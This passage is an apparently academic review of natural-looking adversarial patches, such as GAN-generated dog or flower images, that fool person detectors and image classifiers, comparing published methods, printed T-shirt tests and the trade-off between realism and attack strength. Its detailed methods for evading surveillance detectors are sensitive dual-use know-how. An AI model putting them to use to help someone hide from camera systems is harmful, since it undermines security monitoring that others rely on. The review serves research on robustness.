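### Choosing what the patch depicts

BigGAN is a class-conditional generator, so it takes a label for the kind of subject to draw. Hu and colleagues fix the label at "dog" and search only over $z$, which can change the animal's pose, its colouring and the background. An attacker can choose a subject that suits the place where the patch will appear. Hu and colleagues also made patches of a penguin, a peacock and a bulbul (a songbird). All three worked, though each was weaker than the dog patch trained against the same detector. Every search started from a different picture, so the gap may be due as much to luck as to the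 animal.

The training images determine what a generator without labels depicts. When StyleGAN2 is trained on anime characters, the patch is always an anime face, but the attacker cannot specify a particular kind.

The picture can degrade even with a label. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which searches a pretrained diffusion model, reports that patches easily lose their natural look before the search reaches a strong attack. It guides the generation with a text description of the wanted picture, which works roughly like BigGAN's class label. In its tests, strong guidance of this kind was crucial for keeping the patch natural.

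### What keeps the image natural

Hu and colleagues present the threshold $\tau$ as the control on realism, meant to keep the search near the latent vectors used in training, which cluster around zero. However, the default threshold lets each coordinate reach 50 in size. In training, coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, so one exceeds 4 in size only about once in 16,000 draws, and the largest of the 120 in a typical vector is about 2.8. The default therefore allows the entire region in which the generator was trained, along with vectors up to 50 times as long as a typical training vector.

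The search is also long enough to allow such drift, since its tens of thousands of small updates could move a coordinate past 50 if the gradient kept pointing the same way. Other factors probably do more to keep the patch looking like a dog. The search starts from a realistic picture, the label stays fixed, and the frozen generator can only combine features it learned from photographs. The detection loss also cannot fall below zero, so moving further gains little once the detector misses nearly everyone.

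A tight threshold still helps patches look natural, since people who ranked patches with different largest latent values tended to find those with larger values less natural. A threshold of 50 mainly keeps the values from growing uncontrollably.

Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, had earlier used a gradual penalty instead of a hard limit. Their attack is an appearing attack: it searches a pretrained generator of company logos for a logo that a detector reports as a traffic sign. Drivers see logos everywhere, on shops, cars and billboards. The loss rewards the detector for assigning the chosen sign class to any of its candidate boxes, and adds a penalty based on the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the latent vector's coordinates:

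$$D=\frac{s^2+m^2-1}{2}-\log s$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ from the standard normal. It measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and it is zero when $m=0$ and $s=1$. If the coordinates spread out to $s=3$, the penalty rises to 2.9, whereas a threshold of 50 would have no effect. The logos looked worse without the penalty, and Kotuliak and colleagues judged those made with it to be about as natural as the generator's ordinary output.

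The penalty can also miss a single extreme coordinate, because it depends only on the mean and the spread. If one coordinate in a vector of 120 reaches 10 while the others stay typical, $D$ is only about 0.11. A low threshold would catch that coordinate, so the two constraints would complement each other.

Within 2,000 steps, the logo search found a working logo in 67 and 76 percent of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5 percent against the faster detector SSD MobileNet. Of the logos that worked on one Faster R-CNN version, 51 to 64 percent also worked on the other, which shares much of its design, and 17 to 28 percent worked on SSD MobileNet. Kotuliak and colleagues also printed nine logos and photographed each from six positions. The detectors often reported traffic signs with confidence above 90 percent, while two ordinary logos triggered no detection from any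 position. The control group was small, but the generator evidently does not produce sign-like logos every time.

### Flowers that work on almost any photograph

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues keep the image natural by barely changing the latent vector. They attack image classifiers with pictures of flowers, and aim for a universal patch, one that makes the classifier give the same wrong label to any photograph containing it. This is harder than PS-GAN's task, because PS-GAN adapted each patch to its photograph and counted any wrong label as a success.

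They did train their own generator, but with little effort: an off-the-shelf GAN program and 945 unlabelled flower pictures from the web. The search draws a random latent vector, generates a flower, cuts away its background and pastes it into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs, where it covers little of the main subject. It then lowers

$$L=-\log P(\text{target}\mid x')+\lambda\log P(\text{true class}\mid x')$$

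averaged over the batch. The first term rewards the label the attacker wants and the second punishes the correct one. Each step moves every latent coordinate by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and after one complete walk no coordinate has moved by more than 0.2. If the flower fools the classifier on enough of the batch, Doan and colleagues test it on other photographs. If it does not, they discard it and draw a new vector.

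No threshold is necessary, because a standard normal coordinate shifted by at most 0.2 is still an ordinary value. The method sorts through many generated flowers and slightly adjusts the promising ones. It can succeed only if some flowers near the generator's ordinary output already have a strong effect on the classifier.

Doan and colleagues found patches using 100 ImageNet photographs and tested them on all 50,000 in the validation set. Four patches, aimed at the labels "custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch", forced the chosen label in 94.1 to 95.1 percent of photographs, across three classifiers. The conch patch's success rate stayed between 91.8 and 96.5 percent at nine different positions in the image, so the effect does not depend on covering the main subject.

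The controls support this. Randomly chosen flowers covering a fifth of the image raised the share of misclassified photographs from 21.1 to 30.5 percent on a sample of 1,000, and plain coloured patches raised it to 24.9 percent. Those figures count any wrong answer, whereas the adversarial flowers had to produce a specific one. Resemblance may help with some targets, since an artichoke is a flower bud, and custard apples and pineapples have a scaly surface that looks a little like petals. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, a flower patch produced the label "car" 90 percent of the time.

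The patches transferred only moderately well between classifiers, even when any misclassification counted as success. A patch found on WideResNet50, an accurate network, fooled other classifiers more than 60 percent of the time. A patch found on the less accurate SqueezeNet fooled SqueezeNet itself 99 percent of the time but WideResNet50 only 36 percent of the time.

Natural-looking patches also need to be larger. The flowers cover 10 to 20 percent of the image and lose much of their effect when smaller. When Doan and colleagues also let the attack change the generator's weights, without requiring realism, patches covering 2 percent of the image forced the chosen label 98 percent of the time, on average over 14 labels. These patches had noise-like patterns instead of flowers.

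### Searching without the detector's gradients

The searches described so far need the target model's gradients, but a latent vector is short enough that an attacker can also search by trial and error.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this before anyone applied latent search to patches. They altered whole images and needed to start from a particular one, so they trained a second network, the inverter $I$, which takes an image and returns a latent vector that reproduces it. Their search looks for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

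$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $x$ is the original image. The simplest version samples thousands of vectors close to $I(x)$ and widens the range until one of the resulting images changes the classifier's answer. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was four times as fast. Both use only the classifier's output.

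When the search changes a whole image, the classifier's new answer may be correct. To turn the answer from "church" to "tower", for example, the search narrowed buildings, sharpened roofs and in one case changed a tree into a tower. A patch on a shirt avoids this problem because the wearer is still a person whatever the patch depicts.

Random sampling becomes inefficient when an image has to fool a detector on many photographs. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, instead estimate the gradient from the detector's outputs. Their method, BBNP (black-box naturalistic patch), uses BigGAN and a loss much like that of Hu and colleagues, except that it adds up the scores of all person boxes. In each round it makes $n$ copies of the current latent vector, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each, generates the patches and measures their losses $L_i$. The estimated gradient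 is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\epsilon_i$$

This is an evolution strategy, a method that tests random variations and moves towards those that do well. The formula works because the loss near $z$ is approximately $L(z)+\sigma\, g\cdot\epsilon_i$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Over many random directions, the contribution from $L(z)$ averages to zero and the second term leaves $g$. For example, suppose there is one latent number and $\sigma=0.1$. If noise values of $+1$ and $-1$ give losses of 0.70 and 0.74, the estimated gradient is $(0.70-0.74)/0.2=-0.2$. The loss falls as the latent number rises, so the next step increases that number.

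A careful estimate of the direction needs two trials per coordinate, or 240 for a latent vector with 120 coordinates. Lapid and colleagues used between 50 and 110, which made the estimate noisier. They allowed each query-based method 110,000 trials. Each trial tests one candidate patch, but the formula averages the patch's loss over a set of photographs, so the number of images sent to the detector could be much larger. BBNP also requires the detector's confidence scores, which some systems do not return.

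At first the patches became highly abstract, even though BigGAN had a class label. Lapid and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards patches classified as the intended class by ResNet-50, an image classifier unrelated to the target. They also used a threshold of 10, lower than 50 but still far outside the normal range. An image can still score highly with ResNet-50 without looking right to a person, which is the same weakness that adversarial patches exploit.

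They compared the attacks on the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The table gives each detector's average precision (AP) for detecting people, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Evolution strategy on pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search in latent space | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
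| BBNP | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| Latent search with gradients | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |

The evolution strategy on pixels estimates gradients in a similar way to BBNP, but has to adjust 196,608 colour values. Its patches hardly worked. Their scores of about 78 on the first two detectors are close to those that Hu and colleagues measured for patches of random noise on detectors of the same types, so most of their small effect probably came from covering part of each person. Restricting the search to the latent space makes 110,000 trials much more effective, but the restriction alone is not enough, because random search in the same space gave weak results.

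BBNP's row somewhat overstates its typical performance because it gives the best of eight runs for each detector. On Tiny-YOLOv4, those runs ranged from 16.3 to 33.3. On L-DETR, a transformer-based detector, BBNP did far better than the search with full gradients, although exact gradients should be an advantage. Lapid and colleagues ran the gradient method with its published default settings, which may have been poorly suited to L-DETR.

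### Both routes on the same detector

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried joint training and latent search against YOLOv3. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they required a single patch at a fixed position in the image to suppress detection of every object around it, including objects it did not touch. They first optimised patches for one street photograph with cyclists and cars.

For joint training they used DCGAN, a small generator that produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, and 1,385 photographs of single flowers. Their first version updated the generator only for realism and adjusted the patch's latent vector to attack the detector. These patches were distorted and had no effect on surrounding objects. A second version also updated the generator using the detector's loss. These patches looked like flowers, but the flower kept changing, for example from a dandelion after 2,000 rounds to a daisy after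 4,000. Progress was also unsteady. In a run without mirrored training images, the detector's confidence in one nearby box rose from 0.52 after 2,500 rounds to 0.68 after 5,000. A third version, with a single combined update of the generator, suppressed more of the neighbouring boxes but no longer produced flowers.

During latent search with a pretrained generator, the patches from DCGAN grew darker with every round, and a BigGAN daisy turned completely black. The black patch still hid one of the people next to it. The patches probably darkened because black satisfies both parts of the loss. A dark square impairs detection a fair amount by covering things, and a uniform colour has a total variation of zero.

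Blending the patch with random values in every round helped only BigGAN, whose flowers stayed visible against a black background. With DCGAN, it produced noise. Randomly changing brightness and contrast and adding a little noise worked better. DCGAN's patches remained flowers, and BigGAN's daisies appeared against what looked like a field, although the detector's confidence for some nearby objects was slightly higher. Hu and colleagues, however, found that training with blur or random occlusion often made their search unstable and the patches unrealistic.

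Pavlitskaya and colleagues then trained universal patches on 1,101 photographs containing people, cars or bicycles, and tested them on 45 others.

| Patch | Person AP |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3 |
| Black square | 55.2 |
| Conventional patch | 28.4 |
| Pretrained BigGAN, three patches | 32.0, 39.3 and 41.8 |
| Pretrained DCGAN | 41.2 |
| Joint training with DCGAN | 46.0 |

A daisy patch made with Hu and colleagues' code scored 40.4. That code trains patches for clothing, so the test's fixed position put this one at a disadvantage.

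The black square alone lowered person AP by 25.1 points, and the conventional patch lowered it by 51.9. Compared with the black square, the conventional patch lowered person AP by a further 26.8 points, the patches from pretrained generators by 13.4 to 23.2, and the patch from joint training by 9.2. Mean AP over all classes is much less informative here, because the black square alone reduced it from 43.8 to 4.2, and one of the BigGAN patches left it slightly higher, at 4.4.

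Part of BigGAN's lead comes from patch size. Its patches measured 128 by 128 pixels, four times the area of DCGAN's, so the same black square cannot be an exact control for both. The fairest comparison of latent search and joint training is when both used DCGAN, where the results were 41.2 for latent search and 46.0 for joint training. A gap of 4.8 points on 45 test photographs is weak evidence that latent search makes stronger patches.

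The difference in appearance was clearer, but it also depended on the generator. BigGAN's universal patches looked the most natural. The universal DCGAN patch was so distorted that the flower was unrecognisable, even though it was trained with the same transformations that had preserved DCGAN's flowers on a single photograph. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not try joint training with BigGAN, because training it on ImageNet takes too much computing power, but they suggest that a larger generator might improve joint training too.

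## What happens when the patch is printed and filmed

Printing changes a patch's colours, and the camera then reduces it to a few dozen pixels before it reaches the detector. PS-GAN's scrawls kept most of their effect on a real road sign, but a sign is flat and rigid, so the result may not carry over to a shirt, which folds and turns with its wearer.

### How printing and filming alter a patch

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the loss by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average about 46 percent less vivid. Attackers who penalise unprintable colours tend to use a standard list of printable colours instead of measuring their own printer.

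An attack can still work with duller colours if the attacker plans for them. Shrestha and colleagues designed patches for vehicle roofs seen from the air and restricted some of them to the measured colours. The restriction strengthened the attack on three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and weakened it on two of four object detectors. Hu and colleagues used no colour penalty, but the images from their generator, like the generated eyeglass frames, probably contain fewer extreme colours than a conventional patch and so lose less when printed.

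Distance removes fine detail. If a patch is $R$ pixels across and $s$ metres wide, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, the number of patch pixels that merge into one camera pixel along each side is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

A BigGAN picture 128 pixels across might be printed 30 centimetres wide on a shirt. If the wearer is 1.7 metres tall and fills 170 pixels of the image, each camera pixel covers one centimetre, so the print is 30 camera pixels wide. Each camera pixel then spans about 4.3 patch pixels ($\rho \approx 4.3$), and the camera loses any texture finer than about four patch pixels. At twice the distance, the print is 15 camera pixels wide.

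A flat print also looks narrower when it turns away from the camera, and at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. Folds in cloth hide strips of the picture and bend the rest, while light changes the picture's brightness and contrast. In simulated scenes, Shrestha and colleagues found that the patch's success rate against one model fell from 69.1 percent at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Viewing angle also mattered, with success falling from 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. Part of this decline occurred because they had trained the patch only on views from almost directly overhead. The time of day mattered less, with success between 10.8 and 17.4 percent.

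### Training over simulated views

Designers usually use expectation over transformation to keep a patch working when it is printed and filmed. The method, also used to make a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle, optimises the average result over many simulated views. For clothing, these views can include bends and creases.

Averaging over viewing angles can make a patch less effective at the easiest ones. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score to 0.1 when it faces the camera but leaves it at 0.9 when tilted, and another gives 0.4 in both positions. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so training favours the second pattern, although the first is much stronger when facing the camera. Shrestha and colleagues measured a related drop in success on 24 aerial images. Patches optimised for one image each succeeded every time, while a single patch optimised for the whole training collection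 succeeded 58.3 percent of the time. Neither kind had colour restrictions.

### The dog shirt

Hu and colleagues printed a 40 by 30 centimetre dog patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer beside a person in an ordinary shirt. Both stood about two metres from the camera and took a step back and forth and from side to side. The detector was YOLOv4-tiny, which the patch was trained against. Its recall for the person in the ordinary shirt was 100 percent in all five locations. For the person wearing the patch, recall was 23.8 percent in a laboratory, 24.5 percent in a living room and 38.5 percent in a hallway. Outdoors, it was 44.3 percent on a balcony and 43.1 percent on grass.

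The patch was not trained on simulated rotations, folds or blur, but it still hid its wearer in most frames after being printed and filmed. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt, so the locations were not too hard for it. But nobody wore a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so the test cannot separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of any large picture on the chest.

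A test with one wearer cannot show how much results vary between people. Frames from one video resemble each other, so filming the same person for longer is no substitute for filming someone else. Five locations are too few to tell whether daylight, the background or something else made the patch weaker outdoors.

Per-frame recall is also a poor measure of how long a person stays hidden. If misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 23.8 percent would miss the wearer in ten consecutive frames only about 7 percent of the time. Real misses cluster because the pose and light hardly change from one frame to the next, so long gaps are more likely than that. Even so, a surveillance system that needs to detect the person in only one frame would often succeed.

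### Why simulated transformations helped so little

Hu and colleagues then tested digitally whether training on simulated transformations makes a patch more robust. The table gives the AP of YOLOv4-tiny when the test images include the transformation. Without any transformation in training or testing, AP was 8.67.

| Transformation in the test | Patch trained without it | Patch trained with it |
|---|---|---|
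| Rotation in the image plane | 13.42 | 10.16 |
| Creases | 12.77 | 15.03 |
| Blur | 12.92 | 15.07 |
| Rotation out of the image plane | 26.25 | 27.77 |
| Random shifts | 30.15 | 31.63 |
| Random occlusion | 34.92 | 37.25 |
| All together | 63.37 | 60.44 |

Training with in-plane rotation helped against rotation, but it weakened the upright patch, raising AP from 8.67 to 15.11, because it optimizes the average result across angles. For each of the other five transformations, training with the transformation made the result worse by 1.5 to 2.3 points. Differences that small could come from the random image where each search starts.

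In the combined test, the dog patch kept little of its advantage over a blank square. The detector's AP was 60.44 with the dog patch, compared with 59.66 with a plain white patch and 64.74 with a grey one. This comparison is rough because the blank squares were not rotated or occluded.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the generator's latent space may be too limited to contain a picture that is robust to all the transformations at once. A latent search can adjust only 120 numbers, and each added transformation rules out some of the pictures that would otherwise work. Their results also fit other explanations. The patch trained on all the transformations still reached an AP of 14.99 when tested without them, so the search did find an effective picture. It may have missed a more robust one, especially as blur and occlusion often made training unstable. Or the combined transformations may be too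 severe for any patch to withstand. A conventional patch, trained and tested in the same way, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

*DAP* (2023) tested the limit more directly by running latent searches against YOLOv3 with different thresholds on the latent vector. With the default threshold of 50, AP rose from 47.57 without transformations to 52.07 with noise, rotation and creases. With a threshold of 100, AP under the same transformations was almost unchanged at 51.76, so a larger search region did not produce more robust pictures. However, these patches were weak even without transformations. Hu and colleagues had reached 34.93 against YOLOv3, so the *DAP* results are limited evidence about the best picture the generator can produce.

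### Dropping the generator

The response in *DAP*, short for Dynamic Adversarial Patch, is to give up the GAN and optimise pixels again, while pulling them towards a chosen photograph $N$. For a patch $P$ with $n$ colour values, the similarity loss is

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}|P_{i,j}-N_{i,j}|\Big)^2$$

The loss is the square of the average difference $m$, so its slope is $2m$. The slope is 0.4 when $m$ is 0.2 and 0.1 when $m$ is 0.05. The loss therefore pulls the patch towards the photograph less strongly as the two become more alike, which allows small changes that help the attack. The optimiser can make these changes anywhere in the picture, which a latent search cannot do. However, the attacker has to choose the photograph, and the choice greatly affects AP. Against YOLOv3-tiny, AP was 6.54 with a dog, 18.43 with a bicycle and 42.67 with a cat.

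Training also includes simulated creases. Each crease is a random line across the patch, and pixels move parallel to it by a distance proportional to

$$1-\frac{d^2}{w^2+h^2}$$

where $d$ is a pixel's distance from the line, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. In a patch 100 pixels square, a pixel 50 pixels from the line still moves 87.5 percent as far as one on it. The result is a gentle slide and skew. Real folds also hide parts of the picture and cast shadows, which this formula leaves out.

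| Patch | YOLOv3, no creases | YOLOv3, creases | YOLOv3-tiny, no creases | YOLOv3-tiny, creases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 34.93 | 77.37 | 10.02 | 69.20 |
| *DAP* | 32.63 | 37.70 | 6.54 | 15.44 |

On these AP figures, creases make the GAN patch useless and hardly affect its rival. But only one of the two patches was trained with creases, so the comparison cannot show that the GAN caused the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' crease test, where AP rose only from 8.67 to 12.77, though they used a different detector and simulation. The GAN patch's scores without creases are identical to those its creators had published, so they may come from a different set-up than the scores with creases. *DAP* also compares four patch sizes and reports 6.54 for the largest and 15.44 for the second largest, so it is unclear whether the rise came from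 creases or from a smaller patch.

One person held up the printed patches in front of YOLOv3-tiny. The pixel-optimised patch hid the person 75 percent of the time and the GAN patch 30 percent. After crumpling, the rates fell to 65 and 20 percent. The accompanying text gives rates ten points lower for the pixel-optimised patch in both conditions, but these are still much higher than the GAN patch's.

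### Size, distance and light

Patch size changes the outcome more than most of the transformations. Hu and colleagues varied the scale of the patch relative to the person and found that the AP of YOLOv4-tiny was 1.64 at scale 0.3, 17.27 at 0.2, 36.82 at 0.15, 74.60 at 0.1 and 95.04 at 0.05, where the patch had almost no effect. Larger patches also cover more of the body, so without blank patches of each size for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop in AP comes from the pattern. At scale 0.3, people who filled more than a fifth of the image were harder to hide, with an AP of 13.50 compared with 1.41 for the rest.

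As a person walks away from the camera, the patch stays the same size relative to them but loses detail. Zheng and colleagues tested this by photographing printed patches of 30 types with a phone at three, six and nine metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The attacks weakened considerably as distance increased, and AP rose from about 60 percent at three metres to 85 percent at nine. They also weakened in brighter light, possibly because the person was more clearly visible to the detector. The 540 frames include only 18 per patch type, barely more than one for each combination of distance and light, so the averages over all types are more reliable than the result for any single type. The researchers do not report physical results for natural-looking patches separately, and they leave patches printed on clothes to future work.

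In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) isolated Hu and colleagues' GAN patch in rendered scenes with a 3D human model. The control was clothing with an unoptimised random camouflage pattern. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Distance | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN patch | 41.5 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Random camouflage | 16.8 | 24.0 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 32.2 |

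The patch's success rate in the first row stays about the same beyond three metres, but the second row shows that the detector also misses more people without the patch as distance increases. The patch's lead over the control falls from 24.7 points at three metres to 1.1 at six, and is only 4.4 at nine. The control is not an exact match, because the camouflage covers all the clothing and the patch covers only part of it. Repeating the GAN patch across the whole outfit raised its overall success against YOLOv5 from 37.7 to 66.7 percent, probably in part because some of the pattern is then visible from every side.

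### Printed tests from 2026

The natural-looking patches in recent physical tests are mostly no longer made with GANs. In *Diff-NAT* (2026), Yan, Zou and colleagues made patches with a diffusion model and attached prints 40 centimetres square to volunteers. In their example photographs, four older YOLO detectors miss people with these patches but still detect people with the GAN patches. The photographs show that the attack can work but, without success rates, not how often.

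Wang and colleagues had whole outfits made. Their camouflage consists of small tiles whose shapes and arrangement the attack optimises. During training, they rendered the clothed 3D figure from many sides and in varied light instead of distorting a flat picture. They filmed people indoors and outdoors wearing this clothing, an earlier adversarial camouflage and ordinary camouflage. Their pattern succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at most angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage, a control missing from the dog shirt test, had almost no effect. The clothing looks natural in that it resembles military camouflage, but it would still be noticeable in an office.

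The evidence on newer detectors comes from digital tests. In rendered images, a tile pattern trained against YOLOv8 succeeded 63.2 percent of the time against YOLO26, a 2026 detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also adds all its patches digitally, and uses "physical" to describe the assumed type of attacker. None of these studies tests a printed and filmed GAN patch against a detector as recent as YOLO26.

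Patches can also fail completely in printed tests. Shrestha and colleagues put scaled-down prints of their roof patch on two model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs at distances equivalent to the simulated altitudes, and the patch never succeeded. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of no success in 21 independent trials is $(1-p)^{21}$, which drops below 5 percent only when $p$ exceeds 13.3 percent. The result is therefore compatible with the 12.1 percent success rate they report in simulation. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the 13.3 percent limit rises to about 35 percent.

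## The trade-off between attack strength and natural appearance

Natural-looking patches usually impair detection less than conventional ones, even before printing. Hu and colleagues call this trade-off inevitable. Its size is hard to measure because few comparisons train both kinds of patch against the same detector, and some of the measured gap may come from weak generators or poor searches for effective patches.

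### Why a natural patch should be weaker

Hu and colleagues argue that making an adversarial patch look more natural weakens the attack. A patch works because it contains distortions that the detector responds to strongly, even though they have nothing to do with whether a person is there. A detector trained on a large collection of photographs has already learned to ignore most naturally occurring distortions, so the more natural a patch looks, the fewer of the detector's weaknesses the attacker can exploit.

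If this is right, an ordinary picture stuck on a person should have little effect on detection. *Diffusion to Confusion* tested unoptimised generated pictures on YOLOv4-tiny. They left AP at 63.84, almost the same as the 64.74 that Hu and colleagues measured for a plain grey patch. What an ordinary picture depicts therefore seems to make little difference to the detector, and the loss of AP comes from covering part of the person.

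But training mainly teaches a detector to handle typical images, while an attacker looks for exceptions. The latent search of Hu and colleagues found a dog picture that reduced YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 8.67, so the detector had not learned to ignore every picture of a dog. The argument gives a reason to expect natural patches to be weaker, but it can't be used to calculate how much weaker.

A simpler argument needs no assumptions about training. Let $\mathcal A$ be all patches an attacker could print, $\mathcal N$ the natural-looking ones among them, and $L$ the attack loss, where lower means stronger. Every patch in $\mathcal N$ is also in $\mathcal A$, so

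$$L^*_{\mathcal N}=\min_{\delta\in\mathcal N}L(\delta)\;\ge\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal A}L(\delta)=L^*_{\mathcal A}$$

The best natural-looking patch can be as strong as the best unrestricted patch but never stronger, because an unrestricted search can also choose any natural-looking patch. This is guaranteed only for the best possible patches, compared on the same detector, patch size and set of photographs. The two patches could also be almost equally strong.

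Real searches stop short of the best patch. If the natural search misses its optimum by $e_{\mathcal N}$ and the unrestricted search misses its own by $e_{\mathcal A}$, the measured gap is

$$\text{gap}=(L^*_{\mathcal N}-L^*_{\mathcal A})+e_{\mathcal N}-e_{\mathcal A}$$

Only the difference in loss between the best possible natural patch and the best possible unrestricted patch is inherent. Suppose these losses are 0.05 and 0.02, but the searches miss them by 0.03 and 0.10. The natural patch found then has a loss of 0.08 and the unrestricted one 0.12, so the natural patch is the stronger attack, even though the best possible unrestricted patch would be stronger still. Something like this probably happened with the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, which outperformed frames optimised pixel by pixel, and with the black-box search of Lapid and colleagues, which was far more effective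 in latent space than on pixels.

### Varying the naturalness of a patch

The most direct way to measure the trade-off is to relax the naturalness constraint gradually while keeping the rest of the attack unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this with PS-GAN, which turns a doodle into an adversarial scrawl for a traffic sign. They let the patch differ more and more from the doodle and measured the classifier's accuracy.

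| Distortion of the doodle | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Level 1, the standard version | 12.5% |
| Level 2 | 10.9% |
| Level 3 | 7.8% |
| Level 4, the loosest limit | 1.5% |

Each increase in distortion made the attack stronger, as expected from the trade-off. But the first level, at which the patch still resembled its doodle, cut accuracy by 73.1 points, and the other three together cut it by only 11 more.

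The middle of the table is less reliable than its ends. The four accuracies below the first row are all close to multiples of 1/64, and Liu and colleagues trained in batches of 64 images. If they also tested on 64 images, the classifier got eight, seven, five and one right. The fall from eight to one is unlikely to be chance, but the one-image difference between the first two of these means very little.

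The loosest version was about as strong as conventional patches. It left accuracy at 1.5 percent on traffic signs and 4.7 percent on ImageNet photographs, compared with 3.1 and 4.7 percent for LaVAN, a conventional patch method. The standard version left accuracy on ImageNet at 25.0 percent. Both versions use the same kind of generator, so the difference comes from the limit on distortion rather than from an inability of the generator to produce strong patterns. But the limit ties each patch to one particular doodle, which is much more restrictive than requiring a natural picture of any kind, so the result doesn't show how much attack strength is lost by making patches look natural in general.

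Hu and colleagues made five patches from latent vectors with different largest values and asked ten people to rank the patches by naturalness. The patches ranked as less natural were stronger against YOLOv4-tiny. If the five patches matched this pattern exactly, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 120.

Even so, five patches are too few to separate the effect of naturalness from that of other differences between them. A search that runs further from its starting point tends to produce both larger latent values and a stronger attack, so the ranking may reflect how a typical search with one generator progresses. Patches made under similar constraints also differ widely in attack strength. A peacock patch trained against YOLOv4-tiny scored 25.16, compared with 8.67 for the dog, and three anime faces from StyleGAN2 scored between 34.34 and 40.24. StyleGAN2 has 512 adjustable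 latent numbers and BigGAN has only 120, so a shortage of them doesn't explain why the faces were weaker.

### Comparing both kinds of patch with a grey square

Hu and colleagues also compared their GAN patches with plain controls and the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues. The table gives AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, where every detector scores 100 without a patch.

| Detector tested | Grey patch | GAN patch trained on this detector | GAN patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny | Conventional patch trained on YOLOv2 |
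|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 12.06 | 34.68 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 34.93 | 37.79 | 22.51 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 10.02 | 21.69 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 22.63 | 46.80 | 12.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 8.67 | 8.67 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 42.47 | 59.97 | 39.41 |

On YOLOv4-tiny, the natural look seems to weaken the attack only slightly. A grey square lowers AP by 35.26 points just by covering people. The GAN patch lowers it by another 56.07 points and the conventional patch by another 61.49, so the GAN patch achieves 91 percent of the conventional patch's additional reduction.

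That figure favors the GAN patch because the conventional patch was not trained on YOLOv4-tiny. The conventional patch was stronger than the GAN patches on all six detectors, although it was trained on only one of them and each GAN patch in the third column was trained on the detector it attacked. The fair comparison is on YOLOv2, where both patches were trained on the detector they attack and the conventional patch leads by 9.93 points.

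AP scores close to zero also understate differences in attack strength. A patch that lowers AP to 8.67 can lower it by at most another 8.67 points, however much stronger it becomes. A gap of about five points between two strong patches may therefore correspond to a much larger gap on a detector that is harder to fool.

The table also suggests that the searches did not find the best dog pictures. Against YOLOv3, the GAN patch trained on YOLOv3 scored 34.93, but the one trained on YOLOv3-tiny scored 28.81. Both came from the same generator with the same label, so the search that targeted YOLOv3 missed a better picture that the generator could produce. Using that picture would have cut the conventional patch's lead on YOLOv3 from 12.42 points to 6.30.

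### What happens on an unfamiliar detector

When Hu and colleagues tested the YOLOv4-tiny patch on Faster R-CNN, a detector the attacker had never seen, AP fell from 100 on clean images to 59.97. A grey square accounts for 38.46 of the 40.03 points lost, so the optimised pattern contributes only 1.57, which could easily be noise.

The conventional patch also lost strength on Faster R-CNN, but it kept a much larger share. Its lead over the grey square fell from 61.49 points on YOLOv4-tiny to 22.13, about 36 percent of the original effect, whereas the GAN patch kept about 3 percent. The argument about training suggests one possible explanation. If natural pictures offer fewer ways to fool a detector, the search may have to rely on peculiarities of one detector that others do not share. These results alone cannot confirm that, because they compare only two patches, which also differ in how and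 on what they were trained.

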